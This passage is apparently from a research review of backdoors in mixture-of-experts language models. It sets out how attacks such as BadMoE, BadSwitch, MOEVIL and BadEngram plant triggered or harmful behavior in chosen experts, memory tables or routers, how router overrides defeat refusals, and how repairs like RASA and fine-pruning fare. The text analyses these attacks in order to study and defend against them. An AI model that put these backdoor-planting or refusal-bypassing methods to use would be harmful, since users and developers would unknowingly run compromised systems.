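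An average usage rate can hide experts that are rarely used. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) counts an expert as cold if it receives less than half of an even share of tokens. By that standard, 28.5% of the experts in OLMoE were cold, compared with 11.0% in a DeepSeek model and 5.2% in a Qwen model. The paper attributes the difference to shared experts, which take over the processing that every token needs. OLMoE has none, the DeepSeek model has two and the Qwen model has four. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, so comparing the three can't establish it. "Cold" is also a mild condition, since half of an even share in OLMoE is still 6.25% of tokens. Experts that are almost never used appear mostly on narrow data. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) found that, on a set of math problems, some experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite had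 usage rates below 2% and approaching zero.

For rarely selected experts, then, the first premise is mostly false of broad evaluations and largely true of narrow ones, such as a safety test of a few hundred short English questions.

### What load balancing changes

The kind of rarity that remains depends on the text over which developers balance the load. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares otherwise matched models trained with two versions of the balancing penalty. The usual version is computed separately on each small batch, which holds only a few sequences, often from one domain, so the router has to spread even a page of code over all the experts. The other version is computed from how often each expert is used across the whole training batch, so the router can send code to some experts and literature to others as long as the total is even.

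Experts specialized clearly only with whole-batch balancing. Many were selected with a frequency above 0.2 on mathematics, whereas with small-batch balancing none exceeded 0.15 on code, mathematics or English literature. The specialized models also predicted text better and mostly scored higher on benchmarks, so developers have a reason to prefer whole-batch balancing, which leaves some experts rarely used on any one subject. Qiu and several colleagues belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, and this preference may help explain the high concentration of the Qwen models in *DBES*. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a compromise in which a slight additional penalty prevents extreme imbalance within single sequences.

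Balancing can also change how often experts are used in a finished model. Kimi-VL keeps the per-expert biases from training when it runs. *Lit Up but Not Needed* reports that without them, the effective number of experts per layer for image tokens fell from 55 to 31, and the eight busiest experts' share of image routing rose from 27% to 54%. An expert's usage rate therefore depends on the routing settings as well as the model and the data. An evaluator who measures it under different settings from those in deployment may get the wrong list of rare experts.

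Even with all of these fixed, the ranking of experts by load varies from batch to batch. When *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b on batches of math conversations, one expert usually had the heaviest load, but others overtook it in some batches.

### Rare combinations of experts

In a single layer, OLMoE can choose 8 of 64 experts in 4,426,165,368 ways. Over 16 layers this gives

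$$\binom{64}{8}^{16} \approx 2 \times 10^{154}$$

possible combinations per token. No test set could cover a meaningful share of them.

Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, counted the combinations of experts that occur in practice. Their model had 24 layers of 16 experts, and they recorded only the highest-scoring expert in each layer, which still leaves about $10^{29}$ possible paths. With ordinary routing, 7.18 million tokens followed 6.26 million different paths. At least 5.3 million of those tokens, about three quarters, must therefore have taken a path that no other token in the sample took. Rare combinations are normal in such a model, so rarity can't serve as a warning sign.

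Much of this variety may be incidental. Gu and colleagues also trained a version in which neighboring layers share a router. Early in training, they identified its 500 most common paths and restricted it to those for the rest of the run. It averaged 48.9% on the benchmarks, compared with 48.7% for the unrestricted version. However, the model had most of its training to adapt to the restriction, so the result doesn't show that removing rare paths from a finished model would leave its behavior unchanged.

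Harmful behavior could depend on a combination of experts. Suppose three experts in different layers each run on 10% of tokens, and harm results only when all three process the same token. If their selections were independent, this would happen on 0.1% of tokens, although each expert would run about a hundred times in the first thousand. Testing would therefore reach full expert coverage long before the harmful combination became likely. In real models the selections aren't independent, because each router's input changes only gradually from one layer to the next, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The input determines which experts run, so a rare combination is one that few inputs produce. This makes it a rare input condition that is also visible inside the model.

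### Rare input conditions

Wang and colleagues' test with the two OLMoE experts shows that a backdoor triggered by a rare condition can sit in experts that are used often. They planted a backdoor in experts 27 and 10 and used the model to summarize dialogues without the trigger. The altered experts ran on 72% and 55% of the tokens, more than any others in their layer, yet the test gave no sign of the backdoor. The summaries scored 35.07 on a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 34.89 for a model that had received clean fine-tuning. When the trigger was present in the instruction data, the attack succeeded on 499 of 500 inputs.

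A specific trigger can appear far less often than any expert is used. The triggers in this work are two tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Wang and colleagues checked three backdoored models on 2,464 ordinary inputs, including code, chat prompts, long documents and sentences in 15 languages. None of the inputs contained a trigger, and the planted response appeared once, in one model. The first premise easily holds if "seldom" refers to conditions like the presence of a specific trigger, but it then applies equally to a dense model.

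In a few layers of some models, a rare expert and a rare condition are nearly the same. The first layers of DeepSeek-V4 assign experts by token identity, so an expert there is idle only if the test lacks the tokens assigned to it. An evaluator can reach every expert in those layers by running every token in the vocabulary once, but this can't be guaranteed in layers where routing depends on context.

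### Other sparse designs

A model can also skip layers. An early-exit network has output stages at several depths and stops at the first one where its answer looks certain enough. Its last layers can be rarely used, just as an expert can, because easy test questions never reach them. Combinations of layers hardly matter, since a network with 40 possible exits has only 40 paths. To test the last layers, an evaluator can simply turn off early exit and run every layer on every input.

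Adapters are small sets of extra parameters that a system switches on for a particular customer, language or task. An adapter that stays off during a test has a usage rate of zero, whatever inputs the test contains. If a setting in the surrounding software controls the switch, no prompt can turn the adapter on, so the evaluator needs a list of the available adapters. If the system can combine adapters freely, 20 of them allow about a million combinations. Each adapter can also contain a backdoor with its own trigger.

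Conditional memory uses a much smaller fraction of its parameters at a time than an MoE layer does. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, which adds large tables of stored vectors to a transformer. A fixed formula turns the last few tokens into row numbers, and the model fetches those rows. According to *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026), each lookup reads 16 small rows from a massive table. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes Engram layers in two blocks of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a released model.

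A row in such a table is a rarely used component, and the phrase that retrieves it is a rarely met condition, so the two senses mostly overlap. But different phrases can share a row, because there are far more phrases than rows. The model also multiplies what it retrieves by a gate, a number computed from the context, which can suppress a row that doesn't fit that context. A test can therefore retrieve a row without the row affecting the answer.

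Fogel and Cohen (2026), in *BadEngram*, planted a backdoor in this kind of memory without changing the model's other weights. In a controlled Engram model, the attack succeeded on 96.6% of triggered inputs and fired on 0.1% of closely matched inputs without the trigger. Clean accuracy stayed at 99.6%. Restoring the original memory values or closing the gates cut the success rate to at most 0.32%, so the backdoor depended on the retrieved rows.

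## Backdoors placed in chosen experts

For deliberate attacks, the second premise combines two claims: that an attacker can make a backdoor depend on a few chosen experts, and that the attacker gains something by choosing experts that seldom run. Experiments on MoE models give strong evidence for the first claim, but little evidence that it matters how often the experts run.

### Spare capacity in dense networks

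The idea that backdoors sit in idle components predates today's MoE language models. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) reproduced three backdoor attacks on dense networks. A face recognizer identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one person the attacker had chosen. A speech recognizer misidentified spoken digits when a certain noise was present, and a traffic sign detector misread signs that had a sticky note on them. All three networks still worked normally on clean inputs, so they must have had spare capacity to learn the backdoor.

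Earlier researchers had traced this capacity to individual neurons, the units that make up a layer. Some neurons were nearly inactive on clean inputs but became active when the trigger was present, and Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the face and speech networks. This suggests a defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs falls too far.

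They tried this on the last convolutional layer of each network and stopped once clean accuracy dropped by more than 4%. The attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

But deleting the least active neurons changed neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate, so those neurons were unused and did not contain the backdoors. The attack success rate collapsed only when between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. A defender who found one of the unused neurons would have learned nothing about whether the network had a backdoor.

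The defense also works only if the attacker hasn't prepared for it. Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that concentrates the clean and the harmful behavior on the same neurons, so deleting neurons that are idle on clean inputs doesn't remove the backdoor. To weaken it, the defender had to retrain the network briefly on clean data as well as deleting neurons. Spare capacity therefore helps explain how a network can learn a backdoor without losing its ordinary skills, but the backdoor doesn't have to be there, and an attacker who expects the defender to delete idle components has a reason to put it elsewhere.

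### How BadMoE works

In an MoE model, a whole expert can be idle on a given task, which gives an attacker a much larger unit to work with than a neuron. The BadMoE attack of Wang and colleagues exploits this in three steps. The attacker first measures how often each expert in one layer runs on a sample of the target task and picks the least-used ones, usually two. The attacker then looks for a short trigger that the router already tends to send to those experts. Finally, the attacker trains the chosen experts to produce the desired output when the trigger appears and normal answers otherwise.

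Two experts make up 0.8% of the routed experts in Mixtral, 0.2% in OLMoE and 0.1% in DeepSeek-MoE, the three models in the study. The attacker leaves all the other experts unchanged but trains the attention modules, which run on every token.

Attention has to take part because an expert changes only the vectors of the tokens it processes, and the trigger is only two tokens long. If the altered experts run only on those two tokens, attention in later layers must carry the change to the position where the model writes its answer. Even this carefully localized attack therefore depends on components that run in every evaluation.

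How strongly an altered expert can influence its layer depends on the weight the router gives it. As noted earlier, changing a selected expert's output by $\Delta_i$ changes the layer's output by $g_i \Delta_i$. If an attacker alters a set $A$ of experts, these changes add up. The total change $\Delta y(x)$ for a token $x$ that the router sends to the experts in $T(x)$ is therefore limited:

$$\|\Delta y(x)\| \;\le\; m_A(x)\,\max_{i \in A}\|\Delta_i(x)\|, \qquad m_A(x) = \sum_{i \in A \cap T(x)} g_i(x).$$

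The altered experts' routing mass, $m_A(x)$, is the total weight they receive on that token. When it is zero, they have no direct effect on the token, however much the attacker has changed them.

Suppose a layer runs eight experts with equal weights and two of them are altered. Their routing mass is 0.25, so to move the layer's output by a distance of 1, at least one of them must move its own output by 4 or more. Mixtral runs only two experts per token and has no shared experts. If the router sends a token to both altered experts, their routing mass is 1 and they determine the layer's whole output.

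An attacker can therefore choose a trigger that raises the routing mass and train the experts to produce a larger change in their outputs. Large changes increase the risk of detection, because a defender with a trusted copy can measure them. The bound covers only the direct effect on one layer. Later layers might amplify a small change or send the altered vector to different experts.

The bound does not depend on how often an expert runs on ordinary text. An expert that runs on 20% of clean tokens and one that runs on 0.3% can have the same effect on a triggered token if they receive the same weight there. Low usage could help an attacker only in other ways, such as by limiting how much the altered experts degrade outputs on clean inputs or how much later training changes those experts.

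### How often the attack succeeds

An earlier version of the BadMoE paper compared BadMoE with a much simpler attack that uses a rare word as the trigger and trains only the attention layers. The table gives both attack success rates, with BadMoE's first.

| Task | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 100% / 98.8% | 100% / 98.8% | 100% / 100% |
| Topic of news items | 100% / 93.0% | 100% / 82.4% | 99.5% / 95.5% |
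| Sentiment of full film reviews | 98.4% / 50.0% | 100% / 50.4% | 99.9% / 51.0% |
| Emotion in tweets | 91.6% / 54.0% | 99.6% / 77.3% | 100% / 96.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 85.5% / 0.0% | 99.4% / 0.4% | 88.5% / 0.6% |
| Question answering | 74.4% / 27.1% | 99.5% / 90.2% | 99.5% / 81.0% |

On single sentences, the simple attack worked almost perfectly without changing any expert. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in a sparse model outside its experts, and a defender who inspected only the experts would miss it.

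The figures near 50% for full film reviews probably mean that the simple attack failed, since the attacker's chosen answer was "Positive" and about half of these reviews are positive anyway.

BadMoE did much better on the harder tasks, especially dialogue summaries, where the attacker wanted the model to refuse to answer. It also remained more effective when the text or the prompt changed. The success rate of a backdoor planted in OLMoE with single sentences fell by less than two percentage points when tested on full reviews. When the experimenters reworded the instruction for the sentiment task in Mixtral, BadMoE still succeeded on 98.4% of triggered inputs, while the simple attack fell from 98.8% to 9.6%. The same kind of rewording lowered BadMoE's success rate on news topics by about 25 points.

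These comparisons don't show that BadMoE's advantage comes from using idle experts. The attacks use different triggers, and BadMoE could train two experts in addition to the attention layers. Some of its advantage may come from having more parameters to adjust, in a part of the network that the simple attack didn't train.

The current version of the paper, from November 2026, changes the mix of tasks. In one, the backdoored model begins its answer to an ordinary request with an insult. BadMoE succeeded at this on 100% of triggered inputs in both Mixtral and OLMoE, though it was again weaker on the tweets. For Mixtral, Wang and colleagues also report results for four older attacks that do not use the sparse design. Three succeeded on 96.5% to 99.0% of triggered inputs, and the fourth, which edits the model's parameters directly, succeeded on 57.5%. On a task like this, then, targeting particular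 experts gains an attacker only a few percentage points over the best older methods.

The altered models also remained useful. Many backdoor papers compare a backdoored model with the original download, which can make the attack look less damaging than it is, because fine-tuning on a task raises accuracy on it whether or not the data is poisoned. The unmodified DeepSeek-MoE, for example, labeled only 12% of the single sentences correctly, compared with about 98% after any of the attacks. The current version of the paper therefore compares BadMoE with models that received the same fine-tuning on clean data. On unrelated tasks, the backdoor lowered Mixtral's score on a measure of summary quality by 0.39 points and OLMoE's accuracy on product reviews by 2.83 percentage points, drops that a buyer would be unlikely to notice.

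The attacker also has some freedom in where to put the backdoor. In Mixtral, nearly every layer allowed an effective attack, so a defender can't narrow the search much by assuming that the backdoor is in a particular layer. The middle layers preserved ordinary accuracy best. Altering two experts was enough, and in Mixtral altering a third expert slightly lowered the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that in a model with only eight experts per layer, altering a third expert makes clean inputs more likely to reach an altered expert too.

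### Do the altered experts cause the behavior?

A high attack success rate doesn't establish that the two experts caused it, since the attention modules changed too. In the earlier version, Wang and colleagues used pictures of the model's internal vectors to support their claim that the altered experts dominate the layer. At the last token of the input, the trigger moved the vectors much further in BadMoE than in the simple attack. However, the vectors came from the attacked layer, and an expert that processes the trigger's tokens can't affect a different token until attention moves information in a later layer. The shift must therefore have come from altered experts running on the last token, from the retrained attention, or from both, and the pictures don't show which.

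The current version has a much better test. The experimenters took backdoored models in which the attack succeeded on 98% to 99.5% of triggered inputs, and either restored the two altered experts to their original parameters or silenced them, leaving the other changes in place. In both cases the attack succeeded on 0 of 200 triggered inputs, so the true rate is very likely below about 1.5%.

Restoring the experts is more informative than silencing them, because silencing part of a network could stop an attack just by damaging the model. A model with its original experts back should be at least as capable as before, so general damage is unlikely to explain why the attack stopped. The retrained attention modules were still in place but could not produce the behavior without the altered experts.

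This is the clearest evidence for the second premise from any deliberate attack. An attacker can make a backdoor depend entirely on two experts out of hundreds or more. The test shows that these experts are necessary for the backdoor, but not that they produce the harmful behavior whenever they run. The earlier OLMoE example suggests that they don't, because the altered experts 27 and 10 ran on most tokens of clean dialogues and the summaries stayed normal.

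### Does low usage matter?

To test whether idle experts are especially good places to hide a backdoor, Wang and colleagues planted it in highly used experts instead. The attack success rate was between 84.5% and 100%, so busy experts were clearly usable, though the lower end of that range leaves room for some advantage in choosing little-used ones.

An experiment in the earlier version supports the same conclusion. On news topics, Wang and colleagues chose two experts at random instead of choosing the least-used ones, and kept the rest of the method. The attack succeeded on 99.4% of triggered inputs in Mixtral and 98.6% in OLMoE, compared with 100% for the least-used experts. Clean accuracy was unchanged in Mixtral. In OLMoE it was 92.1%, compared with 93.0% for the standard attack and 92.6% for a model fine-tuned without an attack. Wang and colleagues interpret the lower OLMoE accuracy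 as evidence that altering busy experts harms ordinary performance in a model with specialized experts, but a gap of less than one percentage point is weak support for that.

The trigger mattered more than the choice of experts. When the experimenters kept the least-used experts but replaced the chosen trigger with a rare word, the attack success rate fell to 96.0% in Mixtral and 89.4% in OLMoE. Aligning the trigger with the altered experts raises their routing mass on triggered inputs, which is important according to the bound. This works however often an expert is used.

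An attacker who is willing to change more of the model does not even need a specially chosen trigger. The current version reports success rates of 98% to 100% from using a fixed trigger and training all the experts. The earlier version reported much worse results for a similar approach on tweets. Training every expert in one layer either reduced accuracy on clean tweets, as in DeepSeek-MoE, or failed to make the attack reliable, as in Mixtral. This approach can therefore match the targeted attack, but its success may depend on the task and on exactly what the attacker trains. It also changes the model in many more places, so a defender with a trusted copy would have more to find.

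Mixtral also shows that "underutilized" experts can be used often. The two experts that the attacker altered were among the least used in their layer, but the router still chose them for 19.6% and 22.4% of clean tokens, compared with 25% under an even split. Each would run about ten times on a single 50-token question. *MoE-Sieve* counts an expert as cold if it receives less than half of an even share, and both experts were well above that threshold.

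In OLMoE, by contrast, one altered expert ran on only 0.30% of ordinary tokens. The attack could reach a 100% success rate in both models, although their altered experts differed in usage by a factor of more than 60. Mixtral's experts were all used at similar rates, so its low-usage experts ran only slightly less often than the others.

The paper's title has changed accordingly, from describing the infected experts as "dormant" to describing them as "task-underutilized". Wang and colleagues also state that their attack requires experts with low usage only on the target task, not overall. Their results with busy experts suggest that even low usage on the target task is preferred but not required.

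Low usage might still protect a backdoor when a buyer fine-tunes the model. An expert that the buyer's training data rarely activates receives fewer updates, which Wang and colleagues suggest as a reason BadMoE survived further fine-tuning well. This explanation is plausible, particularly for OLMoE, but less convincing for Mixtral, where an expert that runs on a fifth of clean tokens still receives plenty of updates. Testing it would require planting the same backdoor in frequently used experts in one model and rarely used experts in another, then giving both models the same clean training.

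The trigger hardly changes the altered experts' measured usage. In one test, every input contained the trigger, and the altered experts' usage still stayed below the median for their layer. This is because a two-token trigger is a small part of most inputs. The altered experts need to receive a large weight on a few tokens, which has little effect on a count over all tokens.

### BadSwitch and the disagreement about it

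A second attack on MoE language models, BadSwitch, selects the experts in each layer that are most sensitive to the trigger, whether or not they are often used. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, measure this sensitivity by training a model on poisoned data and recording how strongly each expert's training signal differs between triggered and clean inputs. In a second round of training, they let the router choose only among the selected experts when an input contains the trigger, and among all experts otherwise.

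They tested three models, including one from DeepSeek and one from the Qwen family. The attack success rate was 90.4% to 100% on classification tasks and 52.9% to 100% on text generation. The attack sometimes reduced ordinary performance. The backdoored Qwen model's accuracy on news topics was 75.0%, compared with 88.9% for the original.

Wang and colleagues included BadSwitch in their comparison and found success rates mostly under 10%. They attribute the low rates to running it without its control over routing. BadSwitch needs a mechanism that recognizes the trigger and then restricts the router's choices. A person who downloads only the model's parameters and runs them in standard software would not have this mechanism. An attacker who also controls the software would have it, but could then interfere with the model's answers in many other ways.

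However, the missing control can't be the full explanation. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of selected experts in Switch Transformer, an early MoE model from Google that has eight experts per layer and runs one per token. Selecting all eight removes the restriction, so routing is ordinary.

| Experts open to triggered inputs | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 72.7% |
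| 2 | 50.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| 5 | 53.5% | 70.1% |
| 8 (ordinary routing) | 88.9% | 87.0% |

The attack succeeded nearly as often with ordinary routing as with the standard setting of three experts, and clean accuracy was slightly higher. The 100% attack success rate with two experts is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always gave the attacker's label would also reach it. Such a model would have an accuracy of about 50%, since the task has two labels that are about equally common.

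The paper reports attack success rates of 90.4%, 78.4% and 69.9% in different experiments on the same task, with what appear to be the same standard settings. Given this much variation, a three-point difference between restricted and ordinary routing means little.

Other differences between the two studies probably contribute to the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues poisoned half of the examples in their main experiments, compared with 1% in the earlier BadMoE experiments. If Wang and colleagues kept the share low when they tested BadSwitch, the model had far fewer poisoned examples from which to learn the backdoor. The two groups also used largely different models. Most likely, BadSwitch can work under ordinary routing if the attacker controls enough of the training data, but it doesn't work well for an attacker who poisons little of the data and cannot control how the model runs.

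One BadSwitch result suggests that the choice of experts matters. When Zhao and colleagues picked the experts at random, the attack success rate was only 53.4% in one case and 42.0% in another. Random experts worked almost perfectly in BadMoE, which fits the trigger to whichever experts the attacker has chosen. The random version of BadSwitch instead forces triggered text through experts that had no particular connection with the trigger. The results are compatible if success depends on a good match between trigger and experts. Neither study gives a reason to think that the matched experts must be idle.

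### Poisoned experts from outside suppliers

Some developers build an MoE model by combining dense models that other people have trained. They take the feed-forward parts of, say, a math model and a coding model, use them as experts, and train a new router to choose between them. An attacker can then supply an expert without access to the finished model.

Kim, Na and colleagues studied this threat in *MOEVIL* (2025). Their attacker publishes a capable math model that also answers harmful requests, and hopes that a developer will include it in a mixture of experts. In their experiments, the developer combined it with three safe models, for coding, reasoning and medical questions, and trained only the router, which picked two of the four experts for each token. The poisoned expert therefore held a quarter of the expert parameters in every layer, a much larger share than in BadMoE.

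The test gave each combined model 520 harmful requests, and a separate classifier judged whether each answer was harmful. Without an attack, a model built from Llama parts gave harmful answers to 0.58% of the requests, and one built from Qwen parts did so for 2.50%. With one poisoned expert, these shares rose to 79.42% for the Llama model and 64.04% for the Qwen model. Overall, performance on mathematics, coding, reasoning and medical questions stayed close to that of the clean versions.

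Simpler ways of poisoning the math model worked much less well. One trained it to prefer harmful answers to safe ones. On its own, the resulting Llama model gave harmful answers to 96.7% of the requests, but the combined model did so for only 0.8%. The router had been trained on ordinary tasks, so it had not learned to send harmful requests to the math expert. When it did use that expert, a safe expert's output partly offset the effect. Fine-tuning the math model directly on harmful answers kept more of the effect, with the combined model giving harmful answers to 51.9% of the requests.

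These failures are expected given the bound on routing mass. A supplier can make an expert as harmful as it likes, but the expert will have almost no influence if the router gives it little weight. Rare use is therefore an obstacle to the attacker in this setting.

Kim and colleagues made the router choose the poisoned math expert more often. They trained the math model so that its internal vectors at the start of a harmful answer resembled those of a math answer, which led the developer's router to choose the math expert for both. Over the first four tokens of harmful answers, the poisoned expert received more than a third of the routing weight in 11 of 28 layers, enough to guarantee its selection in those layers. Those first tokens matter because a model that has begun to comply usually continues.

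Tests with other routing methods give further evidence that the attack doesn't depend on experts being idle. When the developer removed sparsity by running all four experts on every token, with different weights, the combined model still gave harmful answers to 64.0% of the requests. The share fell to 32.9% in the sparsest version, which ran one expert per token, chosen so that all were used about equally. Adding safe experts also weakened the attack, reducing the share of harmful answers from 79.4% with four experts in total to 54.6% with six.

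The poisoned expert has no secret trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. Plain harmful requests bring out the behavior, and an ordinary safety test of the combined model would reveal it. Testing the math model before the merger would also reveal it, since on its own that model answered 96.5% of the requests harmfully. The attack threatens developers who assume that three safe experts will outweigh a bad one, or who test each model only on the skill they chose it for.

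Safety training after the merger helped, but with a limitation specific to models built this way. Training only the router suppressed one poisoned expert, presumably because the router learned to send harmful requests elsewhere. With two or more poisoned experts, this was largely ineffective because the router had fewer safe experts to choose from and the harmful parameters remained. Training the experts in four of the layers as well greatly reduced the harm, even with two or three poisoned experts, but required training about 3,500 times as many parameters.

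### Vision models

MoE models for images divide a picture into small patches and treat each patch roughly as a language model treats a token. Some of these models save further computation by discarding patches. The router gives priority to patches that show the main object, so patches of plain background may never reach an expert.

This makes a conventional backdoor harder to plant. If an attacker puts a small colored square in the corner of a picture, the model may discard that corner. Different experts may process different fragments of a pattern spread over the whole image. In either case, the model has difficulty learning to connect the trigger with the attacker's label, so the attacker has to poison more of the training data.

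te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025), in *BadPatches*, therefore placed complete copies of the trigger in the patches that the model was most likely to process. Their attacker can alter some training images and their labels but doesn't need exact knowledge of the router, because an ordinary method for finding the main object in a picture predicts well enough where it will look. According to the paper's abstract, the attack succeeded on 83.2% of triggered images when 0.01% of the training data was poisoned, and on 96.8% at 0.05%. The introduction gives the higher figure for the lower poisoning rate, so the exact relation is uncertain, but both rates are very low.

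BadPatches works because its trigger follows the path that ordinary images already take, rather than relying on idle components. Deleting little-used neurons did not remove the backdoor, and the defender also had to retrain the model on clean data. Liu and colleagues had found the same problem in dense networks when an attacker deliberately used busy neurons. The BadPatches attacker got a similar result just by choosing where to place the trigger.

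### Early-exit networks

An early-exit network seems to offer a better place to hide a backdoor than an MoE layer. It stops computing once its answer looks certain enough, so easy test questions might never reach its last layers, which an attacker could train to misbehave.

The attacker would then need triggered inputs to get past the early exits. If the trigger appears in an easy question, the network may stop at an early exit and give the correct answer. To prevent this, the trigger would have to make the early exits less certain, so the early layers would have to respond to it. Even if the harmful answer came from a rarely used part of the network, the mechanism that sends triggered inputs there would therefore be in layers that run on every input.

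Alternatively, the attacker could leave the early layers alone and accept a less reliable backdoor that works only on questions that are already difficult. An evaluator could still reach the affected layers by turning off early exit, but the harmful behavior would appear only if a question also contained the trigger.

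## Harmful behavior that training leaves in some experts

An expert could also come to produce harmful answers without any attacker. Language models learn from text that includes harmful material, and developers then train them to refuse harmful requests. If this safety training corrected some experts and missed others, harmful behavior could remain concentrated in the ones it missed. Researchers have produced something like this by fine-tuning finished models and by overriding their routing, but there is much less evidence that it happens in the models people use.

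### Safety training that routes around an expert

Expert $i$ contributes $g_i(x)E_i(x)$ to the sum that a layer computes. Suppose this expert pushes the model toward answering one kind of harmful request. Safety training can stop the harmful answer by changing the expert's parameters so that $E_i(x)$ no longer pushes that way, or by changing the router so that $g_i(x)$ falls to zero on those requests. The training penalty depends only on the answer and doesn't favor either solution. Once the router stops choosing the expert for these requests, they no longer train the expert, and it stays as it was.

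*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment shortcut" for training that makes a model look safer without correcting a harmful expert. A differently worded request might still reach that expert.

A model can give safe answers even when some of its experts are unsafe. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) describes a model deliberately built this way. The developers added small experts to a base model and trained them on unsafe answers. They then froze these experts and trained only the router, using a smaller set of safe answers, until it combined the unsafe experts to produce safe responses.

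To test whether ordinary safety training takes the shortcut, Liang and colleagues trained all the parameters of OLMoE to refuse three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it. They then made the trained model use the original model's routing while reading each prompt and its own routing while writing the answer. If the training had corrected the experts, the model should have stayed almost as safe with the old routing. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that received a harmless answer, including results for RASA, the repair they propose.

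| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary safety training | Same, with old routing | RASA | Same, with old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| Nested stories | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

With the old routing, the model lost between half and three quarters of the improvement from ordinary safety training. The rest remained, so the training must also have improved the experts or other components. Liang and colleagues report the same shortcut in Qwen3-30B-A3B and in Mixtral, where the share of harmless answers fell by about 40 percentage points.

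This is strong evidence that the model's new safety depended on its new routing, but weaker evidence that harmful experts remained uncorrected. Because the experts and the router had trained together, forcing the old routing on the new experts might disrupt refusals for other reasons. Measuring the model's ordinary abilities under the old routing would help distinguish these explanations.

Liang and colleagues also did the fine-tuning themselves, on a narrow set of jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't show that any developer's original safety training took the shortcut. They did not test models as large as DeepSeek-V3.

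### Repairing the experts

RASA starts by looking for experts that run more often on successful jailbreaks than on the plainly worded versions of the same requests, which the model refuses. With $r_i(D)$ for the usage rate of expert $i$ on a dataset $D$, the score is

$$\Delta_i = r_i(D_{\text{jailbreak}}) - r_i(D_{\text{plain}}).$$

An expert that runs on 20% of the tokens in the jailbreaks and 8% of those in the plain requests scores 0.12. RASA freezes the router, which prevents the shortcut, and trains only the highest-scoring 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer to refuse the jailbreaks. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a jailbreak like its plain version. RASA alternates between these two steps.

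After training on all three kinds of jailbreak, OLMoE gave harmless answers to at least 98% of each kind. Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate of harmless answers rose from between 4% and 9% to 100%. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady, but Qwen3's refusal rate on harmless questions that merely sounded sensitive rose from 5% to 24%. Ordinary safety training led to refusal rates of 50% to 97% on such questions.

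RASA's repair is fairly specific to the attacks in its training data. After training only on persuasion attacks, Qwen3 gave harmless answers to every persuasion prompt, but to only 6% of the nested stories and none of the prompts with altered characters. RASA also did poorly against an automated attacker that adapts over several turns of conversation. OLMoE gave harmless answers in only 20% of those conversations, and in 45% to 55% after the researchers extended RASA to account for earlier turns.

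It is unclear whether RASA found the experts that cause the harm. When Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts to their original parameters, harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts left the rate at 92%. But RASA had trained only the selected experts, so most of the random ones had little or no training to undo. The test therefore shows where RASA put the repair, which may not be where the harmful behavior came from. Training randomly chosen experts instead is a better comparison. It damaged general ability and made the model refuse more harmless questions, so the selection matters at least for side effects.

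The location of the selected experts also depends on the selection method. In OLMoE, selecting experts separately for each training batch put 86% to 96% of them in the first four of 16 layers. Selecting them from scores averaged over all batches spread them almost evenly through the model. An inspector who wanted a fixed list of harmful experts would therefore get a different list from each method.

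RASA's steady results under the old routing are also less impressive than they look, because restoring that routing disturbs a model repaired with RASA much less than one given ordinary safety training. RASA trains the experts with the router frozen and changes the routing very little afterwards, whereas ordinary safety training changed the routing five to nine times as much.

The experts that RASA would have repaired also stayed active under ordinary safety training. Their usage on jailbreaks fell by only 15% to 18%, so an evaluator who measured expert coverage would have noticed almost nothing.

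### Routing configurations that produce harmful answers

Several research groups have shown that someone who controls an open-weight model can weaken its refusals by interfering with a few of its experts or routers. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes "unsafe routes", which are routing configurations that turn a model's safe output into a harmful one. Interfering with five routers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite more than quadrupled the share of harmful requests that succeeded, to 79%. A finer search for unsafe routes in four families of MoE models succeeded on 90% of the requests in one benchmark and 98% in another.

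These results show that models that normally refuse still have the ability to give harmful answers, but they don't show that this ability is in rarely used experts. A route is a combination of choices across many layers and tokens, and each expert on an unsafe route may also do ordinary work on other text.

It also matters whether any real prompt would make the router choose an unsafe route. Jiang and colleagues argue that such routing changes may occur naturally, but they found the unsafe routes by overriding the router. There are so many possible routes that it isn't surprising a search can find harmful ones, and the router may never choose most of them, whatever the prompt.

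Dense models can be fragile in this way too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's internal vectors strongly influences whether the model refuses requests.

### Routing drift after fine-tuning

Routing can change without anyone trying to change it. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how far fine-tuning moves a model's routing on harmful requests. If the original model gives expert $i$ a routing weight of $p_i$ on a request and the fine-tuned model gives it $q_i$, the drift in a layer is

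$$d = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

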